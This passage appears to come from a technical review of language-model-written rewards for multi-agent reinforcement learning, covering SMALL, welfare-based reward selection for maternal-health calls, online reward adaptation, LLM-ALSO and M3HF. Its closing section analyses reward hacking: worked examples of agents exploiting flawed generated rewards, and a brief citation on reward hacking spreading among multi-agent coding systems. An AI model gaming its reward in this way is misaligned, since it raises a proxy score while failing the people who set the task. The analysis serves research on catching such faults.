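People also wrote some of the coordination between agents into the prompts. In Victim-Rubble, they told the language model which pieces of rubble blocked the only passage and that the green agent always went first to victims it could reach. The model still had to work out what the orange agent should do next, but it didn't have to discover how the two agents' jobs were related.

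The rewards did not always measure contribution either. In one recorded episode, the green agent lost points when its teammate made important progress and green did nothing special. Lin and colleagues suggest that this discourages laziness, but it also means an agent's reward for an ordinary step can fall because a teammate did well.

There is still little research on this kind of credit assignment, even when the agents are themselves language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews 69 papers on credit assignment in training language models, only six of which concern multiple agents. *LangMARL* (2026) describes a method for teams of language models in which a central critic reads the whole episode and writes each agent's credit in words. The agents' policies are also in words, so the method can revise them directly.

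### Turning a written rule into a cost

Some instructions set a limit instead of a goal, like the manager's rule of at most one collision per shift. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning handle such limits by maximising expected reward while keeping expected total cost within a budget. Engineers normally write the cost function by hand.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives the cost from a written rule such as "avoid the blue hazard zone". In its method, SMALL, a language model condenses the rule into one clear sentence. An encoder then turns the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Wang and colleagues train the encoder on groups of three rules, two with similar meanings and one unrelated, so that similar rules have similar vectors.

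At each step, a hand-written program describes what each agent observes, and the encoder turns this description into another vector. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, also reads the rule and the description and answers whether the agent is breaking the rule. The cost for agent i is

cᵢ = vᵢ × sᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the language model flags a violation and 0 if it doesn't, and sᵢ is a score that increases with the similarity between the two vectors. For example, an agent inside the blue zone with a similarity score of 0.8 has a cost of 0.8. Another agent just outside the zone might score 0.7 because its description also mentions the zone, but its cost is 0 because it has not broken the rule.

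The similarity score measures how relevant the rule is, not how serious the violation is. A light touch and a violent crash could have similar costs if their descriptions were equally close to the rule's wording.

The agents then learn to maximise

return from rewards − λ × return from costs

The multiplier λ sets the size of the penalty for a violation. These methods usually raise λ while the agents exceed their budget and lower it when they are within it, so nobody has to choose a fixed penalty in advance.

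### The LaMaSafe tests

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, LaMaSafe, with three environments. In Grid, agents look for balls while avoiding hazards such as lava and water. In Goal, simulated robots travel to targets without entering hazard zones, hitting vases or colliding. In Highway, five learning vehicles share a road with five others and must follow one of four rules from the UK Highway Code. The simulator counts the true violations for evaluation, but the agents never learn from these counts.

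The baselines were MAPPO and HAPPO, a related algorithm that allows agents to differ. SMALL greatly reduced violations in all three environments. Rewards were usually similar to the baselines', but were sometimes 10% to 15% lower on the highway. The table gives results for two four-legged robots on an easy layout of Goal, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
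| HAPPO, with the rule's vector as an extra input | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL, with a random vector instead of the rule's | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL, without the yes-or-no judgement | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| SMALL, without training the encoder on similar rules | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| SMALL, without the hand-written description | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Complete SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |

The complete method reduced violations by about three-quarters and reward by 7%. Without the yes-or-no judgement, the robots became so cautious that they lost more than half their reward, probably because they were now penalised in any situation that resembled the rule. The random vector removed the rule's meaning, and violations rose above those of the baseline.

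As expected, these baselines broke the rule more often, since they could read its vector but had no incentive to obey it. Wang and colleagues did not compare SMALL with agents trained on a hand-written cost, so it is unclear how much safety is lost by translating rules from words. They acknowledge that SMALL offers no formal guarantee and that engineers would have to revise the description program for new sensors. The rules concern only single agents or pairs, and none requires a whole team to keep a formation or share a limited resource.

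### Deciding who receives help

When the agents represent people who need help, it matters who benefits from a result as well as who contributed to it. The payoff imbalance used in the Overcooked search doesn't measure who benefits, because it compares the shaping rewards that agents collect during training rather than how well off they are afterwards.

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using data from ARMMAN, a non-profit in India that sends mothers automated voice messages about health. Health workers can also phone some of the mothers to encourage them to listen. In the simulations, they can call 210 of 2,100 mothers each week for 12 weeks.

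Verma and colleagues model this as a restless bandit. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, and each mother is one "arm". She is in a good state if she listens to many messages and in a bad state if she listens to few. The bandit is restless because her state can change even if nobody calls. The mothers are the agents in this model, but they do not learn, and a central planner decides whom to call.

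Finding the best schedule is computationally intractable, so the planner approximates it using the Whittle index. Each mother's index is the extra reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally worthwhile. A high index means a call is likely to achieve a lot, so the planner calls the 210 mothers with the highest indices.

By default, each mother in a good state contributes 1 point per week. Health workers can change these priorities with an instruction such as "prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers". A language model then writes a reward program that might give 2 points for a low-income mother and 1 for anyone else, which raises the index of low-income mothers.

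An earlier system, the Decision-Language Model (DLM), used the language model both to write the programs and to choose among them. Verma and colleagues found that the model's choice could strongly favour one of the groups named in the instruction. The model also sometimes chose a program when another was better for both groups.

### Choosing a reward by a welfare function

The Social Choice Language Model separates writing reward programs from evaluating them. A language model writes 20 reward programs over five rounds. A separate adjudicator then scores each program from the viewpoint of each group and applies a welfare function that the user has selected. The utilitarian function adds the scores, the Nash function multiplies them, and the egalitarian function uses only the lowest.

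Suppose the scores are the percentage by which each group's time in the good state increases.

| Reward program | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |
| D | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 3 |

The utilitarian function selects A, which produces the largest total benefit but does little for older mothers. The egalitarian function selects C, because its worst-off group gains more than under any other program. The Nash function selects B as a compromise. None selects D, since B and C are both better for each group. The instruction "prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers" doesn't determine which of A, B and C to choose, and here the user makes that choice explicitly instead of leaving it to the language model.

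The adjudicator can get its scores from a language model, which rates how well each program suits each group on a scale from 1 to 5, or from a simulator, which measures the results. The simulator needs a reference reward for each group, which a language model also writes and which can be wrong. An example in the appendix asks for a reward that favours young mothers, but the program printed as the answer rewards mothers with a certain level of schooling. If this were the reference reward, the simulator's scores would reflect results for mothers with that schooling instead of young mothers.

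Verma and colleagues prove that small errors in the scores cause only a limited loss of welfare. If every estimate lies between 0.9 times the true score and the true score divided by 0.9, the selected program achieves at least 81% of the best available welfare. Both the proof and the Nash function assume that scores are positive. But the simulator's scores are changes from the default, so a group that loses has a negative score, and multiplying two negative scores gives a positive product.

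### Results for the call schedule

Verma and colleagues tested 12 instructions that each named two groups, on 15 versions of the problem. The mothers' characteristics and their behaviour without calls came from real data, but the effect of a call was synthetic because the real programme had made too few calls to estimate it reliably. The table gives the average change from the default schedule for the two groups. The appendix labels both sets of figures as minimums, but the first set is evidently the sum.

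| How the reward program is selected | Sum of both groups' changes | Worse-off group's change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model selects (DLM) | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Simulator scores, utilitarian | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Simulator scores, Nash | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Simulator scores, egalitarian | +11.5% | +2.1% |
| Language-model scores, utilitarian | +8.7% | −6.5% |
| Language-model scores, Nash | −0.7% | −9.9% |
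| Language-model scores, egalitarian | +8.2% | −1.6% |

The adjudicator clearly outperformed the language model's own selection with simulator scores, but had little or no advantage with language-model scores. Verma and colleagues say that the version with language-model scores still beat all their baselines, but their figures do not support this for every welfare function. A five-value scale may also be too coarse to separate 20 programs.

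The egalitarian function gave up almost half of the total gain without improving the average result for the worse-off group. This result depends partly on the meaning of "low" and "high", which the instruction did not define. The table counts only mothers in the most extreme category, such as the lowest income bracket. When Verma and colleagues counted the three most extreme categories, the worse-off group lost less under the egalitarian function (2.0%) than under the utilitarian one (4.4%).

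Helping one group can also take calls away from people whom the instruction doesn't mention. Verma and colleagues tried to prevent this with a request to keep the distribution of benefits unchanged for all other characteristics. When they added the request to DLM's prompt, the unwanted shift hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.28 on their measure, and the prioritised groups' gain of 6.8% became a loss of 0.3%. When the adjudicator scored the request as a further objective, the shift fell from 0.32 to 0.10 and the gain rose from 13.1% to 15.4%. The adjudicator had an advantage on the shift because it selected programs using the same measure, but it also did better for the prioritised groups.

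## Changing the reward while the agents are learning

Eureka and CARD revise the reward between training runs and train a new policy with each revision. Online adaptation changes the reward during a run, while the same agents keep learning. An operator could then shift a team's emphasis from speed to safety without restarting a run that takes days. But the agents' value estimates, and in some algorithms their stored experience, are still based on the old reward.

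### An instruction as five weights

Keddouri and colleagues studied this problem with QMIX and potential-based shaping. For each environment, people define five features of the state, and a language model sets the weight of each one rather than writing code. In Simple Spread, the features measure how close each agent is to its nearest landmark, how well the team covers all the landmarks, whether agents are about to collide, how spread out they are and how fast they move.

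Given an instruction such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage", a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, returns five weights between 0 and 5. These define the potential

Φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₅φ₅(s)

and the team receives the task reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Five numbers are easier to check than a program and can't refer to variables that don't exist. But they can express only what the features measure.

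The model responds in about 200 milliseconds, so the software can query it before every episode. In the simplest version, which applies each response immediately, the weights vary because Keddouri and colleagues revise the instruction on a schedule and because the model can respond slightly differently to the same instruction. They do not publish the schedule, the wording of the instructions or the size of the resulting changes in the weights.

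### What is left over when the weights change

With a fixed potential, each state's potential enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential changes between steps t and t + 1, the two terms for the state between them no longer match, and the difference remains:

γᵗ⁺¹[Φₜ(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)]

Suppose an episode has two steps, γ is 0.99, and the only feature is the number of landmarks covered. The agents cover one landmark on the first step, and the episode ends on the second, where the potential is zero.

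| Weight on coverage | Shaping on step 1 | Shaping on step 2, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on both steps | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 1, then 3 | 0.99 | −2.97 | −1.98 |
| 3, then 1 | 2.97 | −0.99 | +1.98 |

The formula gives the same result for the second row: 0.99 × (1 − 3) = −1.98. A team that covered no landmark would receive 0 in every row. So when an operator raises the coverage weight mid-episode, a team that has already covered a landmark loses reward for having done so.

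Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 how to prevent this. The software records each state's potential when the agents arrive and uses the same number when they leave:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time of arrival in the old state and t′ is the time of arrival in the new one. In the second row, the weight was still 1 when the agents arrived in the middle state, so the second step subtracts 0.99 and the total is 0 again. With this rule, the shaping rewards telescope no matter how often the potential changes, so the guarantees for single agents and teams still hold.

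To test the result, Devlin and Kudenko used random potentials that never stopped changing. In a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, each state received a new potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. The agent still learned the shortest route, though more slowly than without shaping. They also returned to the coordination game in which two agents must match their actions. The random potentials were often larger than the true rewards, but the agents never settled on mismatched actions, and they found the best outcome more often than unshaped agents. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this guarantee to keep improving a potential throughout training.

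### Old rewards in the replay buffer

In their experiments, Keddouri and colleagues change the weights only between episodes, so the leftover term can't arise within an episode. Because each episode has a single potential, its shaping rewards still telescope, and Devlin and Kudenko's rule would give exactly the same rewards. Problems can arise only when QMIX combines experience from different episodes.

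The replay buffer holds the last 5,000 episodes with their original rewards. If the agents covered their first landmark when the weight was 1, the shaping part of the stored reward is 0.99. If the weight is now 3, the shaping part should be 2.97.

Such a mixture can be harmless. If half of the stored examples of every step carry a weight of 1 and half a weight of 3, they average to the shaping reward for a weight of 2, which telescopes like any other. The error appears when the rewards for some steps are older than the rewards for the steps that follow. Suppose the agents tried one action mostly under the old weight, while most of their experience of the next state is recent. QMIX adds the old reward for the action (0.99) to its discounted estimate of the next state, which now includes −2.97 from the new potential. These add up to the −1.98 from the table, which lowers the estimated value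 of this action but not of its alternatives.

Value estimates also take time to adjust. QMIX computes its targets with a copy of the value network that the software refreshes every 200 episodes. If the reward weights change every episode, this copy always reflects rewards that no longer apply.

### Smoothing and freezing

Keddouri and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the changes. Smoothing moves the weights only a fifth of the way towards the language model's latest answer:

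new weights = 0.2 × latest answer + 0.8 × old weights

If the answer for one feature rises from 1 to 3, its weight becomes 1.4 in the first episode, 1.72 in the second and about 1.98 in the third. Freezing divides training into phases and changes the weights only when a new phase begins.

They trained teams of three agents for 100,000 episodes with each method. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate over five random seeds.

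| Method | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | SMAC 3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4% ± 5.4 | 0.1% ± 0.2 | 98.8% ± 0.5 |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% ± 3.0 | 95.0% ± 2.4 | 96.4% ± 4.3 |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7% ± 2.7 | 95.9% ± 1.7 | 99.9% ± 0.1 |
| Frozen phases | 84.1% ± 4.6 | 94.4% ± 1.5 | 99.8% ± 0.4 |

On Simple Spread, immediate updates did badly with every seed, reaching success rates of only 11.7% to 18.0%. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so the teams never learned the task well. The difference between smoothing and freezing was not statistically significant.

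All three kinds of shaping worked in Level-Based Foraging, where an episode counts as a success if the agents collect at least one piece of food. Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge that fixed, hand-set weights would plausibly have worked too, but they didn't test this. The experiment therefore shows that the five features are useful, but not that using a language model to weight them helps. SMAC 3m left almost no room for improvement.

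Keddouri and colleagues propose that the effect of changing rewards depends on how well the team performs without shaping. If the team can't learn the task at all, even unstable shaping helps. If it is already competent, unstable shaping can ruin its performance, and if it is nearly perfect, shaping has little to add. They call this scheme a hypothesis because the evidence for each regime comes from a single environment, and the environments also differ in how often they give rewards, how long episodes last and what kind of cooperation they require. Which regime a task falls into also depends on the algorithm. Without shaping, VDN succeeded in 49.6% of foraging episodes, while QMIX almost always failed.

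### Testing the diagnosis

Keddouri and colleagues attribute the failure in Simple Spread mainly to the changing potential and the outdated rewards in the buffer, but several of their own results don't fit this explanation well.

With VDN, which uses the same kind of buffer as QMIX, immediate updates lowered the success rate only from 80.0% to 75.2%, a small difference compared with the variation between seeds. Outdated rewards alone therefore don't cause a collapse. Something about QMIX, perhaps its mixing network, must make the problem worse.

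Smoothing also does little to keep the buffer up to date. After the instruction changes permanently, the smoothed weights complete 99% of the change within 21 episodes, but the old rewards take 5,000 episodes to leave the buffer. Freezing has the same problem after each phase change. Both methods still did well, so QMIX can apparently tolerate outdated rewards after an occasional revision. The damage may instead come from constant fluctuation. If the language model's answers vary independently from episode to episode, smoothing reduces the standard deviation of the weights to a third.

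Even this explanation is uncertain. Before choosing a smoothing factor of 0.2, Keddouri and colleagues trained one team with each of six values. The final success rate was 42% with a factor of 0.1, 86% with 0.2, 57.5% with 0.3 and 85% with 0.5. A smaller factor changes the reward more slowly, so if slower changes were simply better, 0.1 should have done better than 0.5. With only one run per value, much of this pattern may be due to chance.

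They also took a trained team with a success rate of 80%, fixed the weights to suit a new instruction and trained it for another 5,000 episodes. The success rate fell to 0.5% or less for all three instructions they tried. They see this as further evidence that late changes destabilise learning. But the weights changed only once and then stayed fixed, much as they do at the start of each frozen phase. No comparison team resumed training with the old weights, so the collapse may have had more to do with restarting the training than with the new instruction.

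One possible reason for this fragility is that the agents valued competing actions almost equally. On Simple Spread, the average margin between those values was 0.027, compared with 0.156 on SMAC 3m, so even a small error in the values could change which action an agent prefers. Keddouri and colleagues rule out the possibility that shaping overwhelmed the task reward, because the shaping reward was only about 5% as large.

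### Recomputing the stored rewards

The most direct fix for outdated rewards is to store the task reward and the features separately. When QMIX draws an old step from the buffer, the software can then calculate the shaping reward with the current weights. This adds only ten numbers per step, five features before the action and five after it. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions PEBBLE, a single-agent method from 2021 that relabels stored experience as it learns from human feedback.

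Recomputing would make every reward in a batch consistent with the same potential, which Devlin and Kudenko's rule can't do for stored experience. Their agents used each step once, as it happened, so they had no old rewards to correct. But recomputing would not bring the value estimates up to date. With new weights every episode, the copy of the value network could still be up to 200 revisions behind.

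Recomputing rewards would therefore probably remove part of the failure, but nobody has shown that it would remove all of it. Keddouri and colleagues did not test recomputed rewards, smaller buffers or MAPPO, which keeps no long-term store of experience. If a run with immediate updates and recomputed rewards returned to a success rate of about 74% on Simple Spread, outdated rewards would be the main cause of the failure.

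Their conclusion that a stable reward is a "necessary design constraint" is too general. Immediate updates worked in Level-Based Foraging, and Devlin and Kudenko's agents learned from potentials that never became stable. Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and describes the relationship between adaptation speed and learner stability as unresolved.

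### Faster learning or a new objective

Potential-based shaping also conflicts with the purpose of online adaptation. It is safe to use because it leaves the best policies unchanged, but an operator who asks for safety instead of speed wants the best policy to change. A potential can help a team discover a cautious way to complete the task and can affect which equilibrium the team reaches, but it can't make the team give up speed for safety if the task reward favours speed.

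Keddouri and colleagues measured success at the original task, not whether the teams followed each new instruction. In a separate test, they gave ten instructions about speed, safety and coordination to a team that had finished training. With every instruction, the team succeeded in 85% of episodes and had the same collision rate. The instructions could not affect its behavior because the agents were no longer learning and their observations did not include the instruction.

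To change the objective, an engineer has to change the task reward or add rewards that are not potential-based. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an attempt to guarantee that such rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged by converting them into potentials that vary over time. Researchers later showed that this conversion can still change the optimal policy. They proposed gradually reducing the shaping reward to zero, so that the agents finish training on the task reward alone. This protects the original task, but it also removes any new objective in the shaping reward.

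### Testing a revision before adopting it

*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) uses language models to speed up learning of a fixed task. It makes far fewer revisions than Keddouri and colleagues do, and tests each one on copies of the team before adopting it. The tasks come from Level-Based Foraging. The shaping potential combines six hand-written features, including progress in collecting food, map coverage and how well the agents divide the food between them. Some features depend on earlier events in the episode, so the paper does not claim the usual guarantee for its shaping.

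The main version of the procedure works as follows:

1. A team trains on the task reward alone, to show where learning fails.
2. The language models propose six shaping rewards over two rounds. Each trains a new team for 850,000 steps, and the most promising reward and its partly trained team begin the main run.
3. After 1 million steps, a language model called the Critic reads the team's scores and a summary of its behaviour, such as failed attempts to collect food, and writes a diagnosis.
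4. A second model, the Generator, uses the diagnosis to propose three new sets of weights.
5. Each proposal trains a copy of the team for 300,000 steps. Another copy, the control, continues with the existing reward.
6. The models see the results and propose three more sets of weights, which the software tests in the same way.
7. A fixed formula compares the copies, and the main run continues from the winner. The process repeats at 1.5 million steps.

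The formula, or validation gate, uses only the task reward:

score = 0.35L + 0.35A + 0.20F + 0.10B − 0.10(G + D)

L is the average return in the last few evaluations, A summarises performance over the whole trial, F is the final return and B the best one. G is the gap between B and L, and D is the standard deviation of the last few evaluations. Since G = B − L, the best return cancels out, and the formula becomes

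score = 0.45L + 0.35A + 0.20F − 0.10D

A brief peak therefore earns nothing in its own right. The formula favours teams that do well throughout the trial and finish steadily.

In one QMIX run, the control scored 0.216 at the first checkpoint and the best proposal scored 0.383, so the software adopted the new reward. At the second checkpoint, the control scored 0.765. One proposal scored 0.767 and the other five scored less, so the reward stayed the same. Wu and colleagues reject near ties like this, but they don't say how large the margin has to be.

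The comparison is stricter than applying every suggestion immediately, but it gives the proposals an advantage. If none of the six changes made any difference and each copy's score depended only on luck, the single control would come first only one time in seven. Requiring a clear margin reduces this problem, and several control copies would reduce it further. The main run keeps both the winning team and its reward, so a lucky copy improves the results even if its reward is no better.

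The trials, unlike smoothing, don't depend on knowing why a change might fail. If an episode lasts at most 50 steps, as in Keddouri and colleagues' version of the game, 300,000 steps contain at least 6,000 episodes, enough to replace everything in a 5,000-episode buffer. The score therefore includes any harm from outdated rewards and the team's recovery.

### LLM-ALSO's results

Wu and colleagues compared LLM-ALSO with the task reward alone, a hand-written potential, and a potential that one language model chose before training. The table shows the average return over training, with a maximum of 1. It omits the hand-written potential, which did about as well as the one the language model chose before training.

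| Grid and team | QMIX, task reward | QMIX, chosen once | QMIX, LLM-ALSO | MAPPO, task reward | MAPPO, chosen once | MAPPO, LLM-ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, 2 agents, 1 food | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 8×8, 2 agents, 2 food | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 8×8, 2 agents, 2 food, short sight | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 10×10, 2 agents, 1 food | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
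| 15×15, 3 agents, 4 food | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

These averages mostly measure how quickly the teams learned. On the 8×8 grids, every method eventually reached a return of about 1. Peak performance improved most clearly with MAPPO on the largest grid, where the best return rose from 0.75 with the task reward alone to 0.98. On the same grid, QMIX reached only 0.10 even with LLM-ALSO, though it trained for about 2 million steps instead of 10 million.

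The algorithm often mattered more than the reward. On the four smaller tasks, where both algorithms trained for the same number of steps, MAPPO with the task reward alone had a higher average than QMIX with LLM-ALSO.

Part of LLM-ALSO's advantage may come from selecting good teams. Its main run starts from one of six partly trained teams, whereas a new team had to be trained from scratch with the potential that a language model chose once. Wu and colleagues tried the full procedure with one language model in place of the Critic and Generator. On the 10×10 grid with QMIX, this version had an average of 0.26 and a best return of 0.94, compared with 0.32 and 0.95 for LLM-ALSO. The separate Critic seems to have made learning faster, but a single model reached almost the same peak.

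### Human comments between phases

In M3HF, a person proposes changes to the reward and a language model translates them. Three cooks learn to prepare a salad in a version of Overcooked, using independent PPO. Wang and colleagues pause training after every 5,000 episodes so that a person can watch a video of the team and comment on it, with at most five comments per training run. The same agents then continue training with a new reward. Independent PPO learns from fresh experience, so no old rewards remain in a buffer.

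GPT-4o decides which agent each comment concerns and fills in a ready-made template. For example, the comment that the red chef should be responsible for the onion becomes

reward for the red chef = −(distance between the red chef and the onion)

Other templates reward a particular action or a particular state of an object, such as a chopped tomato.

This reward is not potential-based. It penalises the chef at every step spent away from the onion, even after another cook has taken over. It also gives the chef a reason to keep holding the onion, much as the screw bonus gave the robots a reason to keep picking up screws. Wang and colleagues use two rules to control such side effects. They reduce the weight of older rewards as new ones arrive, and they raise the weight of the newest reward if the team then does better at the original task and lower it if it doesn't.

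The published procedure also reduces the weight of the original task reward, because it is the oldest in the pool. With a decay factor of 0.9, and ignoring the adjustments for performance, its share of the reward the agents learn from falls to 64% after one comment and 21% after four. The task reward is still used to judge whether a comment has helped.

The table shows average returns in a divided kitchen, where the cooks have to pass ingredients across a counter to make a salad with lettuce, onion and tomato. Delivering the correct salad earns 200 points.

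| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments only at the start of training | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
| Comments turned directly into rewards | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Comments sorted by agent, weights not adjusted for performance | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Complete M3HF | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

Comments on the team's behaviour were much more useful than advice given at the start. For instance, a person can see that several cooks are crowding around the same object. Adjusting the weights helped further, although Wang and colleagues used only three training seeds.

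The size of the advantage over hand-written rewards is less clear. In another comparison using the same kitchen and recipe, Wang and colleagues report a return of 164.8 for M3HF after 400 training iterations. They don't explain how this relates to the 102.7 in the other results. Agents with a simple hand-written bonus for picking up or chopping ingredients reached 68.9 after 400 iterations and 94.9 after 1,000. Independent PPO with no extra reward reached 27.4.

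To test how M3HF handles poor feedback, Wang and colleagues told it after each phase that the cooks had succeeded and had nothing to improve. The cooks did slightly worse than those trained with independent PPO alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that M3HF limits the harm from bad comments, but this comment was only unhelpful, and a confident instruction to do the wrong thing would have been a harder test. Their proof that performance can fall only by a limited amount assumes that each phase trains a nearly optimal policy and that the measured change in performance is accurate.

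They also replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which watched the same videos. It gave vague advice such as "improve coordination", which was hard to turn into a reward, and the team gained little from it. The human comments were more specific, for example that the cooks had used the wrong vegetable or needed to chop it before serving.

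## Generated rewards that are wrong

A definite but wrong reward from a language model can do more damage than vague comments like Gemini's. Su and colleagues call this risk hallucination, where a generated reward looks plausible but refers to things that do not exist or encourages the wrong behaviour. Some faults in generated rewards show up earlier than others, and when a fault shows up largely determines how to catch it.

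| Fault | When it shows |
|---|---|
| The program does not run | Immediately, in a test run |
| The program runs but uses a variable that does not exist, or misreads one that does | When somebody reads the code, or when the team fails to learn |
| The program rewards the wrong behaviour | After training, if something other than the generated reward measures success |
| The instruction is too vague to settle what is right | Possibly never, because people could defend several results |

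### Programs that do not run

Sun and colleagues measured how often generated programs failed to run on CARD's 12 manipulation tasks. All four methods used the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Method | What the model writes | Meta-World | ManiSkill2 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2R | Coefficients for components that people wrote | 2% | 11% | 6% |
| Text2Reward | One complete program | 48% | 47% | 48% |
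| Eureka | Batches of complete programs, then revisions | 24% | 10% | 17% |
| CARD | One complete program, then revisions | 7% | 18% | 12% |

L2R had the fewest failures because the model had the least to write. Text2Reward's failed programs often used undefined variables or ignored the required format. The 48% figure for Text2Reward appears to count single attempts, without its usual repairs. CARD's advantage over Eureka depended on the benchmark. On one task, opening a cabinet drawer, 57% of CARD's programs failed, compared with 9% of Eureka's.

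Newer models make fewer of these errors if the prompt lists the variables they can use. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang et al., 2025) used generated rewards to train a robot hand with touch sensors to rotate objects. Its simulator has more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples. With Eureka's original prompt, the models often made syntax errors or confused variable types. Listing every variable and its type in the first line of the function greatly reduced these failures. The share of programs that ran was 45% for Llama 3.1 405B, 63% for GPT-4o, 76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 92% for o3-mini and 93% for DeepSeek-R1.

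Generated code that runs may still be a poor reward. With the best prompt, GPT-4o's rewards led to success in 84% of episodes and DeepSeek-R1's in only 16%, although DeepSeek-R1's code ran far more often.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give figures for newer models in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which a single agent finds keys, opens doors and reaches goals. Their prompt documented every action and variable. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 80 programs and Claude Opus 5 wrote 76, and the software rejected none of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed 29 extra attempts to produce 80 valid programs. In 14 of these, the software could not find a function in the answer. Another 11 imported forbidden packages, three returned the wrong kind of result, and only one used an undefined name. MiniGrid is much simpler than a robot hand, so these results don't show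 how much of the improvement came from better models.

### Variables that do not mean what the model assumes

A test run catches only faults that cause an error. Programs often look up a quantity by name and supply a default value in case it is missing:

```
if info.get("pot_is_full", False):
    value += 5
```

If the simulator calls this quantity `pot_full`, the lookup returns False at every step. The program runs normally but never gives the bonus. Urgun and Gungor's rule that programs must keep running when a quantity is missing could therefore hide a misspelt name.

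A model can also misread a variable that does exist. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward. When Haiku 4.5 had only a basic description, it sometimes mistook these numbers for directions of movement. With the complete documentation, no accepted program from any of the three models used an undocumented variable or an invalid action number. Software can check names and numbers against the documentation, but it can't check whether the program interprets them correctly.

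### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

Reward hacking occurs when agents raise an imperfect reward by doing the real task worse. Skalse and colleagues gave a formal account of it in 2022, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites them for the central point that optimising such a signal can increase the proxy reward while reducing true performance. If training changes the policy from π to π′, this means

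proxy return of π′ > proxy return of π, but task return of π′ < task return of π

For generated rewards, the proxy is usually the task reward plus the program's output. Suppose one cook can reach the onions and the other can reach the pot, so they have to pass ingredients across a counter. A language model reasons that cooks need onions to make soup and writes this bonus:

```
def reward(cooks):
    values = []
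    for cook in cooks:
        values.append(1 if cook.holding == "onion" else 0)
    return values
```

An episode lasts 200 steps, and each soup earns both cooks 20 points. If they work together, they deliver five soups, and the first cook holds an onion for 60 steps and the second for 45. The first cook can instead pick up an onion at the start and keep it.

| First cook's behaviour | Soups | First cook's total | Second cook's total |
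|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the onions on | 5 | 100 + 60 = 160 | 100 + 45 = 145 |
| Keeps one onion | 0 | 0 + 198 = 198 | 0 |

The first cook earns more by hoarding, and the second cannot stop this. The program passes a test run because it returns one valid number per cook. Urgun and Gungor's payoff imbalance would rise from 0.14 to 1, a useful clue for the language model, but only the soup count shows that the team has failed. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to hoard, as it did with the robots' screws.

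Wang and colleagues document a similar fault in a reward program written by Haiku 4.5. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The program gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. In a short trial, the agent reached the goal 29% of the time. Over three revisions, the model removed the holding bonus and changed several other terms. The agent then succeeded 99% of the time in a training run six times as long. Another program for the same task gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

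In *medR* (2026), language models wrote rewards for learning treatment policies from clinical data. A sepsis policy trained with a reward written by GPT-5 scored 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence. *medR* interprets this as the policy pursuing survival through inefficient or unsafe interventions. It uses this result to support its own method, so an independent test would be valuable.

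Faults of this kind remain even after the coding errors are gone. Wang and colleagues gave the models complete documentation and warned them against repeated bonuses, but on KeyCorridor, a harder MiniGrid task, agents trained on Haiku 4.5's first programs succeeded only 52% of the time, and those trained on Opus 5's succeeded 84% of the time. Some of these failures could be due to bad luck in training. But when Wang and colleagues trained agents on the key-and-door task with every combination of five programs and five random seeds, differences between programs accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%).

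### Instructions that leave the choice open

A program can also do exactly what its author intended and still not be what the user wanted. Su and colleagues give the example "agents should cooperate", which could mean sharing resources, avoiding interference or actively helping each other. Two language models might turn it into these team rewards for a kitchen where both cooks can reach everything:

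```
def reward_a(step):    # cooperate = keep out of each other's way
    return -2 * step.collisions

def reward_b(step):    # cooperate = help each other
    return 2 * step.handovers_used
```

The second program counts a handover only when the receiving cook puts the ingredient in a pot, so passing one onion back and forth earns no reward. Suppose the cooks can either make separate soups or work as a relay, with one fetching onions and the other cooking them.

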